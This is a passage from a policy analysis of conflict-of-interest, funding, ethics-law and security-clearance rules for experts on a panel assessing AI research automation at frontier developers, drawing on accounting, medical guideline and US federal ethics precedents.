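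This would be easy for the panel to adopt as a disclosure rule, and it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out. Using it to exclude people would severely damage the panel, because it would rule out almost every former employee whose knowledge is recent enough to be useful.

United States rules for company auditors go beyond disclosure by barring former employees from auditing any period during which they worked at the company. For a panel on AI research automation, the rule would also cover the earlier period used for comparison. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, so anyone who had worked at Anthropic since then would have helped to produce the figures under review. The rule would exclude the people who know how the company's research changed, though they could still appear as witnesses.

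Another US rule bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. The company can still hire someone from its audit team, but it may then have to find another auditor. This makes a job at the company a little less attractive as a reward for a lenient audit, because the firm could lose a client.

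Copying that rule into AI evaluation could let a company disqualify its own evaluator. If hiring one METR evaluator barred all of METR from assessing Anthropic for a year, Anthropic could remove its best-informed critic with a single attractive job offer. A listed company that loses its auditor can usually find another, although the largest companies have few choices. AI evaluation is a small field, so the rule should apply only to the person who moves, unless the moves become a pattern.

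Job talks are easier to handle. American accountants considering a job with a client they audit must tell their firm and leave the audit until they have turned the job down or stopped seeking it. METR instead had a colleague review the work of the person considering a job, which kept its small team intact. A panel could follow the accountants' rule more easily than METR could, as long as it had a substitute already allowed to see the evidence. The member being replaced could return after turning the job down, or leave the panel after accepting it.

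### Ties to a competitor

AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar that developer's rivals from doing so. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without violating that condition, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is a real but milder example. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

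The other rules would not clearly settle the matter either. The forum's letter opposes ownership by any frontier developer, which is stricter than AEF-1, but it is unclear whether the signatories would count a minority investor as an owner. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's reviewer criteria and changed only the company's name, the stated minimum would not disqualify Goodfire, because it covers an evaluator's financial interest in the company under review but not a rival's financial interest in the evaluator.

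It isn't clear which way such a tie would bias Goodfire. Goodfire would have reason to please an investor that might put in more money, but also to please OpenAI, which decides whether to invite it back. OpenAI could easily have learned of the investment before choosing Goodfire, so it presumably wasn't very worried about bias against itself. The public might worry that the investor and OpenAI would want the same answer, because a finding on research automation could bring restrictions on both.

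Cardiology has a useful precedent. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines together, and they count a panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. A panelist with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

This compromise would suit a panel on AI research automation better than it suits an ordinary evaluation, where a small team writes a report and nobody votes. For example, a panelist who holds shares in Google's parent company could explain to colleagues why an improvement that works on small models often fails on large ones, and then sit out the vote on whether OpenAI had crossed its threshold.

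Barring an expert with company ties from voting may not remove much of their influence. If only one panel member has planned a full-size training run, the others will tend to defer to that person on the points they can't check. Medical guideline panels have this problem too, though cardiologists without ties to a particular company are much easier to find than people with that training experience and no such ties. An AI panel could reduce the problem by including at least two such experts with ties to different companies, and by publishing which members spoke on each question.

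### Relatives, friends and donors

Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to illustrate several conflicts of interest that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch. A brother and sister found an AI company, and their father invests in it. The brother gives his sister all his shares, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus new shares. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job.

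The story is contrived, and nobody has found a case with all of these ties together, but most of the individual ties are familiar from Bak-Coleman's map. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would presumably cover at least the job offer. AEF-1 addresses shares a spouse owns directly, but a sister's shares can matter as much.

Anthropic's ban on close personal relationships is the most specific of the four rules, and a reviewer could probably comply with it by answering three short questions. It applies only to present relationships, whereas the accounting standard that SE Gyges cites also covers past ones. None of the rules specifically mentions friendship.

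Barring candidates who have friends at the company would be unworkable in a field this small. Two people who met at a conference six years ago may be close friends or barely know each other, and it is hard to tell which from a form. It seems more practical to ask candidates to list anyone at the company whose career or feelings they would worry about if the finding were unwelcome. Some candidates will answer less honestly than others, but the question at least addresses whether a relationship could affect their judgment.

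The rules mostly don't cover donors. AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and the minimum requirement in Anthropic's criteria covers the reviewing organisation and its people but not its funders. METR bans gifts from employees of frontier developers, but the ban as stated doesn't extend to investors, so an outside investor with $100 million of Anthropic shares could still donate to METR.

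The engineer's gift could hardly influence METR, but the investor's might. A panel could close this gap by requiring each member's employer to list its largest donors and any substantial holdings they have in AI companies. Some donors would refuse to reveal their holdings, but the appointing body would at least learn something from the refusal.

### Payment in a market with few clients

METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, but some evaluators think charging them is healthier. One is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks developers to pay a fair market price but accepts no payment that depends on the outcome. It also turns down other grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes anyone with a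 financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

An evaluator depends on its funders whether it charges developers or relies on donors. A fee makes the relationship explicit and keeps the evaluator from relying on a few rich donors, but the developer can stop paying and normally chooses which evaluator to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that outside assessments of AI still rely on vendors that the companies select, and proposes a separate body to provide funding and accreditation.

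Accountants also depend on fees from the companies they audit, and they handle this partly by limiting how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees two years in a row, the firm has to consider safeguards such as an outside review of the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

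A specialist AI evaluator would find that limit very hard to meet. Suppose it is paid only by frontier developers, in equal amounts:

- three clients supply 33% of its income each
- five clients supply 20% each
- seven clients supply about 14% each

Under a 15% cap on the share of income from any one developer, an evaluator with a budget of $10 million could take no more than $1.5 million from each. An evaluator funded entirely by developers would need at least seven clients, but only a handful of companies do research that a panel would want to examine. If its only clients were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at most 45% of its income could come from developers, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere.

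Large firms like Accenture can easily meet a limit on the share of revenue from any one client because they have thousands of clients, but most of their staff know little about frontier research. Applied without exceptions, the limit would therefore favour general consultants over the specialists who understand the question. It would also miss dependence on the industry as a whole, because seven AI companies could each supply 14% of an evaluator's income and all want the same verdict.

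Under Anthropic's criteria, a reviewer's "revenue, reputation and success" should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it. The word "entirely" weakens this rule, because an evaluator that earned 95% of its income from AI companies could still qualify. A fixed limit on the share of income from all AI companies, perhaps half, would be clearer, and the evaluator could publish its share every year.

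A ban on all shareholders might also leave too few qualified auditors, because many former staff can't sell their shares freely. One answer is to keep the ban as the default but allow exceptions if the appointing body justifies each one and makes it public.

This seems right for a panel, but only if the justification is specific. A sentence about the person's "unique expertise" would fit almost any candidate. The body should state roughly how large the holding is, which other people it approached and why they couldn't serve, and what the member will be barred from doing. Even then, disclosure is a weak safeguard on its own, since advisers in experiments gave more biased advice after disclosing their incentives. Letting a shareholder discuss but not vote would be easier to defend than giving them full powers and disclosing the holding.

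### The need to be invited back

An evaluator could meet every rule on shares and fees and still need the developer's goodwill to do its next assessment. This is probably the most serious tie to a developer for a group like METR, and the rules handle it least well. AEF-1 has no safeguard against a developer using future access to influence a current evaluation.

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, illustrates the problem. METR (2026) disclosed that it was unpaid and that it wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final version. Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access.

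That was a preliminary assessment, and METR was open about its terms. But METR depended on the developer for most of the facts and gave it a say in the wording, and a checklist about money would not show either of these things. The signatories of the forum's letter, published 17 days later, wanted evaluators to have full editorial control. They also wanted redactions to be time-limited and to protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic's redaction rights over METR's larger assessment that autumn were much broader than the signatories wanted, though its stated reason for using them might have met the letter's standard.

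The signatories also want to protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions from retaliation, such as lawsuits and loss of funding. But they don't explain how to stop a company from quietly becoming less helpful, and the company can always give an innocent reason for that.

Anthropic's criteria come closer in one respect, because they cover a reviewer's reputation and success as well as its revenue. METR gets most of its income from donations, so it would pass on revenue. But its reputation depends heavily on assessing frontier developers, so on a strict reading it might not pass on reputation. If METR failed, few organisations with comparable knowledge would pass. A panel with a legal right to see the evidence would have less of this problem, since its members wouldn't need the company to invite them back, though their employers might still need access for other work.

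### Convictions

Kalkar and colleagues' November paper on verification organisations includes political and ideological conflicts among those that such bodies have to manage. These conflicts don't depend on money or jobs, so financial disclosure doesn't reveal them. For example, an evaluator with no shares or friends in the industry may have spent ten years arguing that AI will soon escape human control, or that such fears are nonsense.

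Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had already attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. People who distrust the movement suspect its members want to find danger because that would justify the regulation they favour. Others, like Bak-Coleman, stress that the movement's donors have money in AI companies. Different critics can therefore suspect the same evaluator of being biased against the industry or captured by it.

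METR's outsider test could cover staff's beliefs as well as their investments, but it requires an outsider whose reaction everyone accepts. A congressional aide who thinks AI safety is a cover for regulation and a researcher who thinks Anthropic is reckless may both be reasonable, but they would lose trust in an evaluator for opposite reasons, so no choice of staff would satisfy both.

A ban on strong opinions would also exclude most of the people who have thought hard about research automation. It makes more sense to ask members for their views. Before members see the evidence, the panel could record how likely each thinks it is that the company has crossed the threshold, and what findings would change their mind. Someone who starts at 95% and names no such findings probably shouldn't vote. If several members start at 90% and several at 10%, a verdict they all accept would be harder to dismiss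 as ideology.

The forum's letter comes closest to this approach. Its signatories want each developer to host several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints, and to let them explain publicly where their conclusions differ. That would help only if the organisations do have different viewpoints, because three evaluators that recruit from the same movement and share the same donors could reach their verdicts separately and still make the same mistake.

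## What would US government ethics law allow?

If the federal government appointed the panel, its members would have to obey federal ethics law, whatever other standards the panel adopted. That law is much stricter than AEF-1 about shares, but it mostly ignores donors, friendships and the need for access. This is partly because the rules for outside advisers come from statutes that Congress did not draft specifically to deal with advisers' conflicts. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) traces the rules to three sets of statutes, on advisory committees, conflicts of interest and federal personnel.

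### Becoming a temporary official

An outside expert who joins a federal panel normally becomes a special government employee, a temporary official who serves at most 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Senator Warren's office (2025) explained that a day counts toward the limit if the expert is paid for it or does more than trivial work. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted about 11 weeks, or 55 days of full-time work. A panel member could complete two such assessments in a year, but assessing a third company would bring the total to 165 days.

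Special government employees may keep an outside salary while they serve, so METR could continue paying a staff member who joined the panel. OpenAI could do the same, but the conflict-of-interest rules would bar its employee from most of the panel's work.

An agency can also appoint someone as a "representative", who speaks for an outside group such as an industry. Representatives are not subject to the ethics laws that bind special government employees (Office of Government Ethics, *Appointment to Advisory Committee as “Representative” versus SGE*, 2003). An agency could seat a developer's own researcher this way, and it would be clear that the researcher was not a neutral judge. Using the label for experts who are supposed to be independent would be an abuse.

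The panel would probably be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers most groups of outsiders who give an agency collective advice. These committees normally only advise, so an official would make the decision. Congress could give the panel the power to decide, but its members might then lose the exemption and the waiver that exist only for advisory committees.

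### What section 208 forbids

The main rule is 18 U.S.C. § 208, which makes it a crime for officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the rule also covers members of a panel that only advises.

The law also treats some other parties' interests as the official's own: those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation where the official is an employee, director or trustee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job. The list leaves out siblings, adult children, friends, unmarried partners and an employer's donors. If an Epoch AI employee joined the panel, Epoch's finances would count, but the Anthropic shares held by the investors behind its largest funder would not.

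A "particular matter" must focus on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) counts a regulation for meat-packing plants as a particular matter, but not a change to safety rules for all employers. A finding that Anthropic had crossed a threshold would clearly qualify. A finding about all frontier developers probably would too, because there are so few of them. General advice on how the country should prepare for AI research automation probably wouldn't, so a member could give it while holding any number of shares.

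The matter must also have a "direct and predictable" effect on the financial interest. This requires a real possibility of gain or loss, but the size doesn't matter. The rule would therefore probably bar a shareholder even though a "yes" verdict could move the share price either way.

Effects that depend on a chain of speculative events don't count under section 208. If a "yes" from the panel automatically brought restrictions, the effect on the developer would be direct. If the panel merely published an opinion that Congress might later act on, a shareholder would have a better argument for taking part. Section 208 would therefore probably exclude more people from a panel with more power.

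The law is lenient toward panelists who depend on a company but have no stake in the verdict. In one of the Office's examples, a university researcher sits on a committee judging a company's heart device while the company pays the university to help develop a kidney device. The researcher may take part because there is no evidence that the verdict would affect the contract. By the same reasoning, a professor whose students use free computing credits from OpenAI could probably judge OpenAI, unless the credits depended on the result.

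### Small shareholdings and outside jobs

The Office exempts small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and their minor children:

| Shares the family owns | Limit |
|---|---|
| In companies that are parties to the matter | $15,000 in total |
| In other companies that the matter affects | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the parties |
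| In companies affected by an industry-wide matter | $25,000 in any one and $50,000 in total |

These limits still apply. None of the rules the Office of Government Ethics issued between February 2023 and March 2026 changed them, and its guidance through November 2026 contains no new limits. The office's *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000.

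Shares in a private company get no exemption, however few. An expert with $500 of shares in a private developer could not help make a finding about the whole industry, even though an expert with $20,000 of shares in Google's parent company could. Diversified funds, including ordinary index funds that hold some AI companies, are exempt without limit. Funds that concentrate on one sector are exempt up to $50,000.

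Advisory committee members have another exemption, which the Department of Health and Human Services calls the most significant one for them. They may take part in an industry-wide matter that affects their outside employer only as part of a class. For example, a chemist at a drug company may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company is developing such a vaccine.

This seems to let a developer's own staff help judge the industry, but two limits make that unlikely. The exemption doesn't cover shares in the employer, which most researchers at frontier developers have. The class also has to be large enough that no member is specially affected. In another of the Office's examples, an official on leave from a university can't help design a grant programme likely to benefit only two or three universities. A finding about three or four frontier developers looks like a similar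 case.

### Jobs before and after the panel

An official who has sold every share may still have to stay out of a former employer's case. Under the government's Standards of Ethical Conduct, which the Office of Government Ethics (2024) updated, this restriction generally covers employers from the past year. It applies when the former employer is a party to the matter and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. The agency can still let the official take part if the government's need for the official's help outweighs that concern.

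The disqualification from a former employer's cases extends to two years if the employer made an unusual payment of more than $10,000 after learning that the person might join the government. A developer that gave a departing researcher a special bonus of that size for joining the panel would therefore keep the researcher off its cases for longer.

Under Section 208, a member who began negotiating for a job with Anthropic while still serving would have to stop work on Anthropic's case at once.

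The rules become much looser after a member leaves. A former official may never represent anyone else before the government on a specific case the official worked on. Other limits last one or two years and depend on seniority and responsibilities. These limits mainly restrict lobbying the government and don't stop anyone from taking a job. A member could decide in March that Anthropic hadn't crossed a threshold and start work there in April, provided the job talks began after the case ended. A panel would need its own cooling-off period to prevent this.

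### One researcher with three ties

Suppose a researcher left developer A eight months ago and still holds $2 million of vested shares in it. The researcher also owns $20,000 of shares in a publicly traded company that owns developer B, and is married to an employee of developer C. A and C are private companies.

In the first case, the panel judges only A. The researcher cannot take part while holding $2 million of shares in A, and no exemption applies because A is private. Selling the shares would resolve this conflict, but the former-employer rule would still exclude the researcher for another four months unless the agency authorised their participation.

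A's case could also affect the $20,000 holding in B's parent company. A finding that held A back might help B, and the Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as affecting the parent. Because B isn't a party to the case, the exemption's limit is $25,000, which is above the value of the holding. However, the limit applies to the family's shares in all affected companies combined, so on a literal reading the exemption is unavailable until the shares in A are gone.

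The marriage to C's employee creates two interests. The spouse's salary probably isn't a problem, because a finding about A is unlikely to have a predictable effect on one job at C. But the spouse probably also owns shares in C. If a finding against A would directly help C as a competitor, those shares bar the researcher too, and the shares aren't exempt because C is private.

Now suppose the panel makes a single finding about the whole industry:

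| Tie | Finding about A alone | Finding about the industry |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million of shares in A | Barred | Barred |
| Job at A until eight months ago | Barred unless the agency authorises it | Probably no bar |
| $20,000 of shares in B's parent | Exempt once the other affected shares are gone | Exempt once the other affected shares are gone |
| Spouse's salary at C | Probably no bar | Probably no bar, unless the finding threatens the job |
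| Spouse's shares in C | Barred if C is directly affected | Barred |

The former-employer rule covers only matters with specific parties, so it wouldn't apply to a general report by the panel. If the report gave a separate verdict on each company, however, the government could treat it as several such matters and apply the rule.

The researcher couldn't easily judge B either. B's parent would count as a party in that case, which lowers the limit to $15,000, so the researcher would have to sell at least $5,000 of the parent's shares. The shares in A might still be a problem. Recusal would cost the researcher no money, but it would leave almost no cases to work on.

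### Selling the shares or getting a waiver

Selling the shares in A would solve the largest problem, if A allowed the sale, but the tax could be a serious deterrent. If almost all of the $2 million is profit, federal tax at the top rate of 23.8% would be up to $476,000, before any state tax.

The U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements* lets full-time officials defer the tax on such a gain if they put the proceeds into permitted investments within 60 days, but it expressly excludes special government employees. The researcher would have owed the tax on selling eventually, but few people would pay it now, and give up any future rise in the shares, for a few weeks of work on a panel.

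Even full-time officials can defer tax only on capital gains. The Office of Government Ethics says it cannot extend this relief to income that counts as pay, which can matter to people who hold stock options. Selling the spouse's shares in C might not help for long, since C would probably keep granting the spouse new shares.

The agency could instead grant one of two relevant waivers under section 208. The ordinary waiver requires the appointing official to find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the person's work. The other is only for special government employees on advisory committees, and requires the official to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

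For the researcher, the advisory committee waiver looks far easier to justify. The agency may consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without the conflict. With perhaps a few hundred people in the pool, it could make a respectable case. The agency would have a harder time arguing that $2 million is insubstantial, because the researcher would gain or lose $200,000 if a verdict moved A's value by 10%.

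Under either test, the agency may also compare the holding with the person's total wealth. Two million dollars may be most of what a former engineer owns but a tiny fraction of a billionaire's wealth, so a waiver for the billionaire is easier to defend. The comparison makes some sense, because people care more about losing most of their savings than a small part of them. But it favours investors over researchers, who are more likely to have the knowledge that the panel needs.

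A waiver can limit what the member may do, so an agency could let the researcher explain A's training methods to the panel but not vote. Section 208 requires agencies to give the public copies of waivers on request. But for advisory committee members, the copy can't describe a holding in more detail than the member's financial disclosure report requires.

Panel members would normally file the confidential report, Form 450, which requires them to name their main holdings but not their value. The public might therefore learn that a member owned shares in A without learning whether they were worth $2,000 or $2 million. In 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced a plan to use its online database to list people who receive ordinary waivers, but the plan didn't cover advisory committee waivers. A panel that wanted to reveal the size of a holding could ask the member to publish it.

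### What a stock listing changes

Once A's shares trade on an exchange, the exemptions for small holdings become available. The $2 million is still far above the limits, but the researcher no longer has to sell all of it. To judge A alone, the researcher could keep up to $15,000 of its shares if no other holdings were affected. If B were affected too, the limit for the two together would be $25,000, so with $20,000 in B's parent, the researcher could keep only $5,000 of A.

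A panelist working on an industry-wide finding could hold $25,000 of stock in A and $20,000 in B's parent, plus up to $5,000 in C if C were also publicly traded. This assumes that any lock-up on the shares has ended.

A holding can also rise past the limit in the middle of a case. The Office gives the example of an official whose shares in a contractor grow from less than $15,000 to $17,500. The official has to stop work on the contract, get a waiver or sell the excess. A standing order to sell whenever the value passes the limit can avoid the problem. Shares in a newly listed AI company could easily rise that much during an 11-week assessment.

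A listing makes the shares easier to sell, but the tax bill is the same as before.

### How the rules worked for David Sacks

The most prominent test of these rules in AI policy is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks, according to Fortune (2025). He was also selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo that Axios (2025) reported on in June 2025.

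Sacks kept many other investments and received waivers for them. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes a March 2025 waiver covering general matters "concerning the digital asset industry". By December, Sacks and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

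Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, because they permit conduct that would otherwise break a criminal law. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, so the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

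Sacks sold far more than most panel members could afford to, but Clark's complaint was about the holdings Sacks kept. Outsiders had trouble judging whether those holdings were substantial because his financial disclosure report wasn't public, as a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website pointed out. Senator Warren's office also questioned whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days his status allowed.

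Section 208 leaves waiver decisions to the official who appoints the person, and that official usually wants the person to serve. The regulations require the official to consult the Office of Government Ethics only "when practicable". The Lever noted that the president had fired the Office's director a month before the March waiver. A panel's critics would therefore have reason to look closely at who signed its waivers, even if each was legal.

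As another safeguard, advisory committee law requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view. But the law doesn't define balance, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. In March 2026 President Trump named 13 people to his council of science and technology advisers, including the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Scientific American reported that all but one of the 13 were leading technology executives. AIP, which publishes science policy news, described this as a striking departure from earlier councils, though the White House said it would appoint more members.

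Much of such a council's work is broad policy advice, which section 208 doesn't cover. A panel that judged named companies would face much tighter limits on its members' finances, but the vague balance requirement would do little to guarantee a mix of opinions about AI.

Britain leaves even more to official discretion. The staff of its AI Security Institute are civil servants, who must declare any shares they or their close family own if they could use their position to benefit those holdings. Their department then decides whether they must sell, with no fixed limits like the American $15,000. This would let the institute treat $500 of private shares sensibly, but it relies more on the manager's judgement. Britain is stricter about later jobs, at least on paper. It can make some departing officials wait up to two years before joining a company, while American law would usually let a panel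 member take the job at once.

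## How do security clearances and confidentiality narrow the pool?

An expert who satisfies every ethics rule may still not be allowed to see the evidence. Governments require security clearances before sharing secrets, while companies require confidentiality agreements. A panel judging AI research automation would almost always need access to company secrets, but would need state secrets much less often.

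### Which evidence is classified?

Some tests of dangerous capabilities use classified material. To check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and the government keeps many of the relevant facts secret. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. A panel might also want to know what intelligence agencies have learned about foreign developers. To judge whether a foreign spy agency could steal a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the panel might need to know how that agency breaks into networks.

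Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, accept that some work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks requires classified data. But they warn against overestimating how often, because much biological testing can use harmless questions, such as those that test how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory method.

Research automation probably requires even less. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied on company secrets, not state secrets.

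| Evidence | Who restricts it | Clearance needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and dates of internal models | Developer | No |
| Computing power, headcount and agent logs | Developer | No |
| Improvements to training methods | Developer | No |
| Protection of model weights | Developer, and government for attackers' methods | Sometimes |
| Tests of weapons knowledge | Government, for some tests | Sometimes |
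| Intelligence on foreign developers | Government | Yes |

The top three rows cover most of what a panel would need to decide whether progress has doubled and why. The other rows are more relevant to how dangerous the result is and what to do about it.

The government usually couldn't classify company records, because a presidential order limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A federal panel's own report would be a government document, though, so officials could classify parts of it. Even without a clearance, federal employees are forbidden by a criminal statute to disclose trade secrets they learn at work.

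Non-citizens may also have trouble getting access to unclassified evidence. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, but a panelist on a temporary visa might need a licence to read about some training methods or chips.

### Who can get a clearance, and how fast?

The United States has three levels of clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, for nuclear weapons information, and some intelligence requires extra approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. An expert can get a clearance only if a government agency, or a contractor doing classified work, sponsors them for a job that needs the access.

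Only US citizens can hold a clearance, so a green card isn't enough. If an agency has a compelling reason, it can give a non-citizen with special expertise a "limited access authorization" for a specific project. This access goes no higher than Secret, and investigators must be able to check the person's past ten years. The person may see only what the government would release to their country of citizenship, so a British researcher could get some access, while a Chinese citizen would get practically none.

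Citizens can also be denied a clearance. One of the thirteen guidelines that officials apply concerns foreign influence, meaning relatives, friends, business partners or property abroad that a foreign government could use to put pressure on someone. Officials consider how close the contact is, which country is involved and how strong the person's ties to the United States are, so an American with parents in Beijing isn't automatically barred.

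Britain puts more weight on residence. Security Check clearance, which most people working with secret material hold, normally requires five years of living in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the top-secret equivalent, requires ten. The government reserves some posts for British citizens, but a French researcher who has lived in London for six years could qualify for many others.

American clearances take months, although the official figures depend heavily on which cases they include. The government-wide figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* of the Performance Accountability Council, the federal body that oversees vetting. They group Top Secret and Secret jobs with other jobs of similar risk. The contractor figures are official ones reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs.

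| Average days, start to finish | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Government target | 75 | 40 |
| Defence contractors, all cases, 2026 | 243 | 197 |

METR completed its assessment of Anthropic in 11 weeks, about half the time a Top Secret clearance takes even by the faster figure. For contractors, the longest stage is the decision after the investigation, which takes 126 of the 243 days. The government-wide figures leave out the slowest tenth of applicants, and a naturalised AI researcher with family abroad is more likely than most to be in that group.

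None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organisations had not accurately recorded or reported how long clearances took.

### How many researchers could qualify?

There appears to be no public data on the citizenship of the people who could judge AI research automation. The available figures cover broader groups and mostly record where people were born or studied.

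CSET identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States, of whom 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China and 14 from India. But most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, so many of the immigrants may have been citizens for decades.

Conference papers indicate where younger AI researchers took their first degrees. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. By 2022 the Chinese share had risen to 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) puts the two shares at a combined 75% that year, so the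 American share was about 37%.

The country where a researcher took their first degree is only a rough guide to their origin, and a worse guide to their citizenship. Of 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked in the United States, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and 40 of them were professors there. Many have had time to naturalise, but we can't assume they have. In 2023, 48% of China-born and 59% of India-born workers in American science and technology jobs were not citizens, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026).

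A rough estimate is possible from two figures for 2021 in NCSES's *The STEM Labor Force*, a federal statistical report. About 58% of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates were foreign-born, and about 60% of foreign-born workers across science and engineering were US citizens. If the 60% also held for computer scientists with doctorates, every 100 of them would include:

- 42 people born in the United States
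- 35 naturalised citizens
- 23 non-citizens

The share of non-citizens is probably higher in AI, because the field is young and naturalisation takes years. Non-citizens made up nearly half of new American PhDs in AI-related subjects, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). If the pool has 300 people and between 23% and 50% are not citizens, a citizenship rule would remove roughly 70 to 150 of them before anyone checked their shareholdings.

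The effect is larger for a whole panel. Nine people drawn at random from a group with 23% non-citizens would all be citizens only about one time in ten. If half the group were non-citizens, that would happen about once in 500 draws. A rule that every member must hold a clearance would therefore change the membership of almost any panel chosen for expertise alone.

### Do cleared experts tend to work for industry?

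Requiring clearances doesn't favour industry in general. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors make up only about a quarter of the people enrolled in the main form of continuous vetting, the automated checks that follow a clearance. Most of the others are soldiers and civil servants.

Frontier AI is probably different, because the government employs few people who have planned a large training run. A developer with a classified contract can sponsor its own researchers for clearances, but a non-profit evaluator that does no classified work can't. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Those researchers would need no new clearance to judge a rival, but OpenAI pays them and they probably own shares in it.

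The US Army provided another example in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Army officers normally have to qualify for at least a Secret clearance, and McGrew had overseen the kind of research a panel would examine.

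Four officers and an unknown number of OpenAI researchers don't establish a pattern, and there seems to be no public count of cleared AI experts by employer. Lists of government advisers don't help much, because membership of an advisory committee doesn't reveal whether a person holds a clearance. For example, Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026) reported that the department named a 21-person committee in February 2026, whose members with AI experience included people from Nvidia, Google DeepMind and a national laboratory.

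The national laboratories are the obvious place to find cleared experts who own no shares in a developer. Their staff know large computers well, but most have never trained a frontier model. An appointing body in a hurry would be tempted to choose people with both a clearance and frontier experience, and these people are likely to have closer ties to developers than the pool as a whole.

### What may former staff tell a panel?

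A security clearance does not release former staff of AI developers from their confidentiality obligations. Staff normally sign nondisclosure agreements that continue after they leave, and trade secret law would bind them even without a contract.

Suppose a former Anthropic engineer sits on a panel judging OpenAI. OpenAI reports that five of its agents' forty improvements worked at full scale, and the engineer thinks this is a poor result because Anthropic's agents did much better. The engineer can vote accordingly but can't tell the other members why without breaching confidentiality. The other members would have to trust the engineer's judgement without hearing the reasons, or ignore the person they appointed for this knowledge. Anthropic could give permission, but it has little reason to help a panel compare its methods with a competitor's.

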